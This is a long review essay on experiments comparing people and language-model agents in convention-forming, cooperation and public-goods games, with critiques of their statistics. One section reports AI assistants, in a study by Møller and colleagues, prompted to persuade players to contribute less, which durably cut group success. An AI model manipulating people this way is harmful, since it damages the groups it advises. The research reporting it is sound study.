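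Centola and colleagues explain how a quarter of a group can change the name the rest use with a model in which people choose whichever name has served them best in recent rounds. They fit the model with a memory of about 12 rounds. If 15% of partners use the new name, a person will meet it in most of the last 12 rounds about once in 1,500 times. If 25% use it, that happens about once in 70 times. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so above a certain minority size, switching leads to more switching. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal, since it depends on factors such as how far back people remember.

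Among agents, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one in 48) to 67% (16 in 24) in experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Some Llama 3.1 populations dropped the weaker letter without any committed agents. Bin Tareaf could estimate the tipping point for seven models. Populations of two models tipped at 20%, which in a group of 24 is only about one agent short of the human figure, and the other five needed 30% or more.

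A committed minority can thus change the conventions of both people and agents, but the size it needs to be doesn't transfer. Anyone estimating how many coordinated accounts could change the habits of an online community should not take the number from an agent-only society.

### Five mixtures describing one figure

These experiments used only people or only agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, by Lin Chen and colleagues, tests some mixtures of the two in a related game. Groups of 24 described a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, over 40 rounds. In each round the software paired everyone at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence about the same figure. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people came from Chinese universities and earned more for higher scores. They knew that any partner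 might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were in the group.

To compute the score, a program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the two lists. Identical sentences score 1. The group's consensus strength is the average score over all 276 pairs of members in the last round.

| Agents | People | Agent share | Consensus | Change from people only | Straight line from 0% to 75% |
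|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 | – | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.751 | +8.0% | 0.700 |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.534 | −23.1% | 0.708 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.594 | −14.5% | 0.715 |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 | +4.3% | 0.725 |

A researcher who knew only the first and last rows would see consensus rise by 0.030. A straight line between them predicts a consensus of 0.695 + (33.3 / 75) × 0.030 = 0.708 at a share of 33.3%. The observed value was 0.534, so consensus fell by almost a quarter where the line predicts a slight rise.

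Part of this dip could come from the way the score averages over pairs. With 8 agents and 16 people, 128 of the 276 pairs contain one of each. If people and agents describe the figure differently, those pairs drag the average down even if nobody influences anybody. The group's consensus is

*C* = (*P* × pairs of people + *A* × pairs of agents + *M* × mixed pairs) / 276

where *P*, *A* and *M* are the average similarities within each kind of pair. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *P* is 0.695 as in the all-human group, *A* is 0.95 and *M* is 0.35. Two camps that ignored each other completely would then score 0.56, 0.58 and 0.70 at shares of 33.3%, 50% and 75%, close to the observed 0.53, 0.59 and 0.73. At 12.5% the same numbers give 0.62, well below the observed 0.75. The fall and recovery in the table therefore don't prove that people and agents disrupted each other. Evidence for that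 has to come from what they wrote.

### How people came to use the agents' wording

Chen and colleagues measured how far people and agents moved towards each other's opening descriptions. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people moved further than the agents did. With only three agents in the group, the agents seemed to move further, but the difference was not statistically significant.

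The content of the final descriptions changed too. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" when agents made up 12.5% of the group, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" when they made up 75%. A language model rated each description from 0 to 1 for how far it compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Six people wrote a quarter of the descriptions in the 75% group. If their descriptions had still averaged 0.80, the group average would have been at least 0.20, even if every agent scored zero. The people must therefore have made far fewer such comparisons, which is hard to explain without influence from the agents.

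Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this pull. All the agents ran on the same model (Qwen2.5-VL-32B), so their first descriptions were already much more alike than people's. They also changed their wording less as the game went on, while people adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds. A person who meets several agents therefore reads much the same description each time, while human partners' descriptions vary. Since the pay depends on matching the next partner, it makes sense to move towards the agents' wording, even for someone who dislikes it.

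Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up 33.3% of the network, they contributed 60.7% of the lasting vocabulary, after correcting for the number of agents and people. An equal contribution per head would score 50%, so each agent did roughly one and a half times as much as each person to spread the words that lasted. At this share, agents influenced the underlying ideas less than they influenced words, but once they made up 50% or more of the network, they influenced ideas more.

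To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues changed the agents' prompts in networks with a 33.3% share of agents. Telling agents to keep their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6%, but more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to words. Telling agents to imitate their partners reduced their influence on ideas and barely changed consensus.

The stubborn agents resembled a committed minority and made up a third of the group, well above 25%, but they made agreement harder and didn't win everyone over. The two situations differ in that the tangram groups had no established convention to overturn, and long sentences can earn money for partial similarity, while names have to match exactly.

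With agents running on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consensus at the 33.3% agent share was 0.725, compared with 0.534 for the stronger model. Chen and colleagues explain that the small model could not keep its wording steady from round to round, so people were free to converge among themselves. If that is right, predictions based on agent share alone will fail whenever the model changes, and more consistent agents may be more disruptive.

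People were also less willing to adopt wording that they thought came from an AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their encounters, guessed whether the partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale for partners they took to be AI, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. Labels also affect how people treat machines in cooperation games, but here people guessed the labels themselves. They may have guessed "AI" because the wording already seemed strange to them.

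The reluctance reversed in the 75% group, although people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the 12.5% group did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity without approval, which is plausible but based on only six people.

### Pairs of people and agents

A second experiment offers a check with a different model, GPT-5, and a different measure of success. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a tangram game for 50 rounds. One partner described a figure, the other tried to pick it out from a grid of ten, and they swapped roles each round.

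| | Two people | One of each | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first 10 rounds | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct choices, last 10 rounds | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, last 10 rounds | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
| Descriptions based on an analogy | 68% | 24% | 5% |

Human pairs and AI pairs both learned to understand each other, though the AIs used long geometric descriptions that hardly got shorter. Mixed pairs improved but stayed far behind. Linear interpolation between the scores of the human and AI pairs predicts that mixed pairs would be 96% correct at the end, but they reached only 70%. Averaging over separate human and AI camps cannot explain this gap, because each pair is a whole group and its score measures whether its two members understood each other.

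Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write short descriptions and use analogies. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human, up from 12% under the original prompt. Accuracy improved a little but remained clearly below that of human pairs, so suspicion of the AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. Jones and colleagues think that partners need to interpret the figures in a similar way before they can build on each other's descriptions. This is consistent with the larger groups, where shared starting points were also important.

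The result for two AIs is less certain. Jones and colleagues note that AI pairs became less accurate over time in a similar game run by Zeng and colleagues, which used pictures of baskets and had one partner give all the descriptions. Mixed pairs did badly in both experiments.

### One group at each agent share

The main weakness of the tangram study with groups of 24 is that it appears to have run only one group at each agent share. Its supplement lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five shares, and each session had 24 members.

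The reported statistics also suggest that Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share. To compare the use of analogies at 12.5% and 75%, they used a test whose statistic cannot exceed the product of the two sample sizes. They analysed the last five rounds, in which one group of 24 produces 120 descriptions, so the maximum with one group at each share is 120 × 120 = 14,400. The reported value is 14,389. With two groups at each share, the maximum would have been 57,600, and such a clear difference would have produced a value close to that. One group for each of the five shares, the two changed prompts and the weaker model also adds up to 127 people, the total given in the supplement.

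Because there was only one group at each share of agents, the significance tests cannot show how much a second group with the same mixture would have differed from the first. The test for the fall at 33.3% gives *z* = −12.3, but it appears to treat the 24 members as independent, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds and each member's score depends on the other 23. The result shows that this group differed from the all-human group by much more than its members' scores varied.

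Chen and colleagues also adjust the scores in a way that could make the problem worse. They subtract each member's own average over the game and add back the group's average. This leaves the group's consensus unchanged but reduces the variation between members, so tests on the adjusted scores would give even smaller *p*-values. Centola and colleagues, by contrast, compared their minorities across ten separate groups and obtained *p* = 0.01. That *p*-value is larger but more informative about what another group would do.

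The drop at 33.3% is still the best-supported part of the curve. Consensus was also low in two further groups at that share, which used the stubborn and imitating agents, and the pairs in the GPT-5 experiment failed in a similar way. The improvement at 12.5%, the recovery at 75% and the effect of the weaker model each depend on a single group and could change with a rerun.

All the groups also described the same figure. Chen and colleagues shortlisted candidate figures by how much the agents' own model varied in describing them, and a figure chosen for how people describe it might give a different curve. Both sizes of agent were Qwen models, and no group consisted entirely of agents. The agent-only naming game cannot fill in the missing all-agent result, because the share of agents using the same letter and the similarity between two sentences are not on the same scale.

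## Cooperation on a network, agents compared with people

Cooperation allows a stricter comparison than the tangram games because researchers have put agents through an experiment that people had already completed. In the original 2012 experiment, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 625 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, a grid in which everyone has four neighbours. Another 604 people played on an uneven network, where they had between 2 and 16 neighbours. People cooperated at similar rates on both, although theory had predicted more cooperation on the uneven network.

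In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Henrique Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put language-model agents in every position of the same two networks. In each round, a player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperates, the player earns 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. A neighbour who defects earns the player nothing either way. A player with three cooperating neighbours therefore gets 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

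Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave the agents the instructions written for people, including a 20-second limit for clicking a button, and told them in the prompt that their neighbours were human. The researchers report that describing the neighbours as human "substantially affected" how the agents played, so the results depend on the prompt as well as the models.

### Choosing the model that fits best

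Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Llama 4, which behaved most like people, for the rest of the work.

That choice makes the fit on the lattice weaker evidence. Llama 4's average cooperation rate was 0.291, which is 0.077 below the human rate of 0.368. Among nine numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, at least one would be that close to 0.368 about 78% of the time. Results from conditions that played no part in the choice are better evidence.

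The agents, like the people, cooperated at similar rates on the two networks, which is encouraging. A less encouraging result comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the software gave everyone new neighbours each round. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
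| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Reshuffling the neighbours lowered human cooperation on both networks, by about 0.08. Among agents, it lowered cooperation on the lattice but raised it by 0.047 on the uneven network, so on that network not even the direction of the effect transferred. Yet the agents' average is closest to the human one in the last row, so anyone checking only averages would have picked that row as the simulation's best result. The agent figures with reshuffled neighbours each come from a single run, so the reversal needs replicating.

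### The same average from different players

The standard deviations show how much players differed in the share of rounds in which they cooperated. On the fixed lattice, people within one standard deviation of the average cooperated in 20% to 54% of rounds, compared with 22% to 36% for agents. Agents using Qwen3 32B, the second-best fit, also varied less than people did. Giving each agent a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not widen the range. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, however, agents varied nearly as much as people, perhaps because their numbers of neighbours differed so much.

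Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured the mismatch by ranking people and agents separately from least to most cooperative and averaging the gap between players of the same rank. They did the same with hypothetical players who cooperated at random, all with the same probability, set to the human average. On the fixed lattice, the average gap from the human distribution was 0.085 for the random players and 0.101 for the agents. The random players were closer to the human distribution in three of the four conditions, although they had the advantage of being set to the human average.

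The agents' decisions also followed different rules. On the fixed lattice, people repeated their previous choice 64.0% of the time and agents 57.9%. When the number of cooperators is steady, equally many players switch into and out of cooperation each round, so these figures give the chance that a cooperator cooperates again:

1 − (switching rate / 2) / cooperation rate

The chance of cooperating again after cooperating is 1 − 0.180 / 0.368 = 51% for people and 1 − 0.2105 / 0.291 = 28% for agents. By the same reasoning, the chance of cooperating after a defection is 28% for people and 30% for agents. People were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated than if they had just defected. An agent's own last move made almost no difference on average.

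The agents also differed from people in conditional cooperation, which is how they responded to what their neighbours did. After a cooperative move, the agents' chance of cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points across different shares of cooperating neighbours. After a defection, the average difference was 22 points, and as the share of cooperating neighbours rose, the agents' chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's. These response curves barely changed over 20 runs.

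### Adding random players

Some people in the original experiment seemed to have played without a plan. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random. This helped in several ways on the fixed lattice:

- The rises and falls in cooperation followed the human ones more closely (the correlation between round-to-round changes went from 0.28 to 0.47).
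- The distance from the human distribution fell from 0.101 to 0.081.
- Players repeated their last choice 63.3% of the time, almost the human figure.

But the average error in the level of cooperation grew slightly, and the response after a defection still sloped the wrong way. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distribution of individual behaviour moved a little further from the human distribution.

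It is also hard to defend 20% as the share of people who really choose at random. On the lattice, several measures of fit kept improving until 50% or 60% of the players were random, yet it is unlikely that most people in the experiment chose that way. Random players can improve the fit for other reasons. They cooperate half the time, which can raise an average that was too low, and mixing two kinds of player widens the spread. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues present the 20% version as an exploration, not a correction.

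In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game and compared them with published human data. Raising the temperature made the agents' choices more random, but the choices still clustered around one typical choice and did not form distinct types such as habitual free-riders and generous givers. Pooling agents with different settings and prompts came closer to human variation, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

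### When the spread decides the outcome

A classic argument by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows that a missing spread can affect even the group total when people respond to how many others have already acted. Suppose ten people pay into a shared fund, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must stop paying before that person stops too.

| Group | Thresholds | Average | People who stop |
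|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Varied, with one person more patient | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Nearly alike | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the first group, the person with threshold 0 never pays, so the person with threshold 1 stops paying, and so on until the fund is empty. The third group has the same average threshold, but nobody stops. Replacing three of its members with people who never pay would not make anyone else stop, but replacing a fourth would make all the rest stop. A simulation with agents like those in the third group could match people's average willingness to pay and still predict a healthy fund where a real one would collapse.

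Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, they all risk losing whatever they kept. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never failed, because almost every agent paid exactly 2 each round, which brings the pool to 120. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the Qwen agent usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did better with a Qwen agent among them, because they tended to pay slightly more than needed.

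In the same game, agents ignored a change in risk that matters to people. With a 10% risk of loss, a player who pays nothing can expect to keep 36 units, compared with 20 for one who pays a fair share. With a 90% risk, the player who pays nothing can expect to keep only 4. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested paid about the same at every risk above zero. An agent-only test run only at high risk could have made these four models look sensibly cooperative.

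### Groups that overcorrect

Differences between people can also help a group. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which 2 to 17 players share the goal of making their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each player submits a number in each of up to 15 rounds, without talking to the others or seeing their numbers. After each round, the players learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. The models played 18 sessions of ten games, matched to earlier sessions with people.

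When the total was 10 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 8, while groups of agents lowered it by about 14 and overshot. People also learned to leave their number alone, which no agent ever did. This makes the task easier because fewer players are changing their numbers at once. In games with exact feedback, the share of people who never changed their number rose from 4% in groups of two or three to 19% in groups of ten or more.

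Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average with exact feedback and 9.3 when told only "too high" or "too low". In groups of the same size, exact feedback slowed agents down in four of the seven combinations of model and prompt. A manager who used agents to decide what feedback to give a team could therefore choose the wrong kind. All seven combinations beat people in the smallest groups when told only "too high" or "too low", so the agents were not simply worse at the game.

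Mixing different models did not help. Mixed groups of two or three solved only 14% of games with exact feedback, compared with 98% for people. Variety is useful here only if some players keep their numbers while others change theirs. Maini and colleagues trained one model to keep its number more often, and versions that sometimes kept it often solved more games than versions that always or never kept it.

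### Punishment, rewards and free-riding

Public goods games are another case in which the averages match but the mechanisms differ. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

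Llama 3.3 70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the simulation was based on. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, and the agents only 0.06 times. This difference could matter if a person joined the agents, because agents that almost never punish can only respond to a free-rider by withholding rewards. In a group of seven, someone who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 15.4, because each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its owner. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is more than the gain.

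The chance to punish can have opposite effects on people and agents. It raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human data that Teo used, but lowered those of the Qwen agents by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. OpenAI's o1-mini did this 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, though the o1-preview figure comes from one run. The later o3-mini did so 0% to 30% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting.

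*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in a single-round public goods game. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
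| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

In repeated games, free-riding o1 agents led GPT-4o agents to cooperate less. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%, because GPT-4o's decrease was larger than o1's increase.

### Newer models

The network, coordination and sanction experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Rates fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over Google's. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning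 ability did. The newest models played each scripted opponent only once per game, so their exact rates are uncertain.

Cooperation also depends on whether the game repeats. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected almost every time in a standard single-round prisoner's dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in repeated games, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 all cooperated far more with generous partners than with exploitative ones.

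None of these newer tests repeats the 625-player lattice, so they cannot show whether a current model would match the spread of human behaviour there. The one relevant result from the pool game suggests it might not. With the standard prompt, 99.7% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents playing among themselves made the same payment in every round.

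## Games in which people and AI agents play together

An agent-only game shows how agents treat one another, but not how people would treat them. The machine penalty is the drop in people's cooperation when they believe their partner is a machine, even if it plays just as a person would. Researchers have found a large penalty in some games and none in others, so anyone making a forecast about a mixed network has to consider which kind of game the network resembles.

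### Exploiting a partner who is expected to cooperate

One possible explanation is that people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to cooperate less. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* by asking people to predict their partner's choice and make their own. The partner was either a person or an AI that imitated human choices in the same game, and each game lasted one round.

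In the trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player, knowing that the first has trusted them, can then give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% shared the points when their partner was a person, and 34% did when it was an AI.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
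|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant, so distrust explains little of the penalty. In the first three games, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns more by defecting. In the stag hunt, such a player earns 100 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting, and the gap between 86% and 80% is not significant. People therefore took advantage of the AI mainly when doing so earned them more points. The stag hunt result is also evidence against the idea that people simply want to beat machines, since defecting against a cooperative partner would put them ahead of it but earn them fewer points. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not about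 exploiting an AI.

Several language models in the experiments described earlier cooperated almost every time. This benefits everyone when the models play with copies of themselves, but people who know they are playing with such a model may exploit it.

It is uncertain how generally people exploit artificial agents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that the exploitation is not found in every culture. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an online experiment with 1,198 people that participants reciprocated much more when they knew a person would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. Many real agents act for a customer or an employer, so experiments in which the machine's points go to nobody may overstate how badly people would treat such agents.

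### The cost of disclosure over fifty rounds

People could in principle learn that a particular machine is a good partner. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) gave 698 people a chance to do so over at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. As mentioned earlier, they described the partner truthfully to some participants and falsely to others. The bots used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection.

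People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, averaged over partners described as bots and partners described as humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when a partner was described as a bot, whether or not that was true. For most of the game, people cooperated less with bots correctly described as bots than with humans correctly described as humans. This gap closed near the end only because cooperation between people had declined.

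The description made no significant difference in the first round. It did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and the gap lasted through round 50. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but they behaved much like people who had not received the advice.

The bots changed as well. S++ keeps a target payoff, which starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls when actual payoffs are lower. As the target falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target was much lower in games with people than in simulated games between two bots, and it fell furthest when the people knew they were playing a bot. Contact with people can make the same program less cooperative, and this cannot be seen in its record against other bots.

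Evidence on labels is more limited for language-model agents than for S++, which is not a language model. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people played 50 rounds against each of three opponents: a supposed human, a supposed rule-based program and a GPT-4 Turbo agent. The opponent's declared identity affected most measures of cooperation, but only 30 people took part.

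### One machine among people, or a group full of machines

A label that says whether a player is human or AI can lose its effect in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a ten-round public goods game with 236 people, played in groups of three people and one bot. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. The software labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. Under each label, the bot was scripted to give everything, give nothing or match the group's average contribution from the previous round. After each round, people saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other player had given.

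Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would reduce contributions. People in AI-labelled groups gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. The researchers had set 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, and by that standard contributions under the two labels were equivalent. Conditional cooperation was about equally strong under both labels, and contributions declined at a similar pace.

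The equivalence test was not preregistered. It also appears to treat the 236 people as independent, although they played in about 80 groups and reacted to one another's totals, so the interval is probably too narrow. By a rough calculation, the result would hold unless the correlation between group members' average contributions was above about 0.44. Another weakness is that 44 people doubted what they had been told about their group. Leaving them out of the main regression raised the estimated advantage of the human label from 1.1 to 3.1 tokens, which was still not significant.

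The bot's script made no significant difference either. If three people give 40 tokens each, the total is 220 with the fully generous bot and 120 with the one that gives nothing. People could see a difference of that size, but they could not tell who had caused it. Mutzner and colleagues argue that showing only the total also hides the label's effect, because people cannot blame or credit the AI for an action they cannot trace to it. The bot was also only one player in four. Because the bots followed fixed scripts and could not talk, the experiment does not show how people would respond to a language-model agent in the same group.

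However, aggregate feedback cannot be the whole explanation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a 20-round public goods game in groups of four. Every player was a person, but the experimenters told some groups that each player's three partners were machines. Any difference therefore came from what people believed about their partners, not from how machines play. When players saw only the group's total, those who believed they were among machines gave 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less than the others (95% interval).

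When players believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, their groups contributed as much as groups described as all human. Makovi and colleagues included this comparison only as an exploratory one.

| What players saw | One or two of three partners said to be machines | All three said to be machines |
|---|---|---|
| The group's total | No penalty found by Makovi and colleagues or by Mutzner and colleagues | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less |
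| Each player's contribution | Not tested | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens less |

The presence of other people seems to matter more than the kind of feedback. Money put into a pot shared with even one other person benefits a human, which fits the finding that people are kinder to machines whose earnings go to somebody. The untested combination matters most for mixed networks in which every member's actions are visible, such as a work team with one AI member. The penalty could return there if the share of agents rises until few people are left, or if a display shows who did what. Makovi and colleagues provide support for the first possibility, but the second is still a conjecture.

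Makovi and colleagues also let players reward or punish each other at a cost. Either option alone raised contributions but did not close the gap between supposed humans and supposed machines. When both were available, the gap disappeared (95% interval: 1.5 tokens in favour of supposed machines to 2.3 tokens in favour of supposed humans). Their explanation, formed after seeing the data, is that people who believed their partners were machines tended to cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if checking whether the rewards would continue. The possibility of punishment seems to have discouraged this testing, although players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. The punishers were people, however. Language-model agents that almost never punish, like the Llama agents described earlier, may not discourage testing once other players have learned how they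 behave.

### Talking before playing

None of these games allowed conversation, a strength of language models. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against an opponent openly identified as GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing.

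Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single conversation before each game and 85% with a conversation before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated 76% of the time. So when people could communicate, they did not cooperate less with the machine than with other people (the "machine penalty").

The condition without chat shows most clearly what researchers would miss by running only agents. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation almost every time, and when cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases. Two copies of this agent with the same prompt would presumably have cooperated in nearly every round, but when one player was a person, both players cooperated in only 45% of rounds.

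Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of people without chat, so they cannot show that conversation removed a penalty. They also ran both conditions with AI chat at one university, and the human pairs and the condition without chat at another. A difference between the student populations could hardly explain a rise of 35 points, but it could explain the AI's 8-point advantage over a human partner, which had shrunk to 3 points by the last three games. Conversations with the AI could also last three times as long as those between people.

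People seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners even when they cooperated at similar rates. With a human partner, an estimated 40% of people followed tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. With GPT-5.2, an estimated 0% followed tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and fewer than one in six rounds in the AI chat conditions followed a defection. It is therefore unclear how people would treat an agent that gained their trust and then stopped cooperating.

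Conversation helps some agents more than others. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner. They knew whether the partner was a machine and exchanged messages with it before choosing. Agents designed to act fairly drew about as much cooperation as human partners did, while selfish agents and agents designed to always cooperate drew less. A developer who ranked these designs by how much they cooperated in agent-only games would put the agent that always cooperates first, even though people cooperated more with the fair one.

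### AI advisers in a collective-risk game

An AI can also change a game without being one of the players. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played five rounds in groups of up to five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone in the group would lose the tokens they had kept. Players in the AI conditions made a pledge, chatted for at least 30 seconds with an assistant that urged them to give either more or less, and then made their final choice. Some assistants adapted their arguments to the player's attitude to sharing, as measured by an earlier questionnaire.

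| Influence on the players | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group met its target, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| A fixed message urging more | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI urging more | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| AI urging more, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI urging less | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| AI urging less, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The assistants' push towards cooperation worked mainly in the first round and then faded, although they talked to players in every round. Their push towards selfishness kept working through all five rounds.

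Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their selfish assistants pushed for larger changes. They typically suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving about 1 more. Groups without an assistant also averaged just above the 6 tokens they needed, so they had more to lose than to gain. The personalized selfish assistant reduced contributions by 14% but successful rounds by 46%. The results are good evidence that an adviser can do lasting damage to a group that is only just succeeding. Showing that selfish persuasion is stronger in general would require assistants that suggest equal changes in both directions, in groups with as much room to improve as to decline.

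### Testing an agent's design on people

Some researchers have designed agents to help a group and then tested them with people. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), players had five minutes to colour a network's 20 positions orange, green or purple so that no two neighbours had the same colour. They saw only their own neighbours, and everyone earned a bonus if the group succeeded. The experiment involved 4,000 people and 230 networks, and bots held 3 of the 20 positions in some networks.

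The task is hard because a group can get stuck even when everyone chooses sensibly. For example, a player with an orange, a green and a purple neighbour has one conflict whichever colour they choose, so changing colour doesn't help. One of those neighbours may need to change first, but a neighbour with no conflicts sees no reason to. A player who sometimes picks a colour at random can break this kind of deadlock, but will occasionally make a bad move.

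Shirado and Christakis found that bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. The bots helped most when the problem was hard, and part of the benefit came from the indirect effect on people mentioned earlier. The best amount and location of randomness may differ in other settings, and the economist Simon Gächter, commenting on the experiment, suggested testing other networks and incentives.

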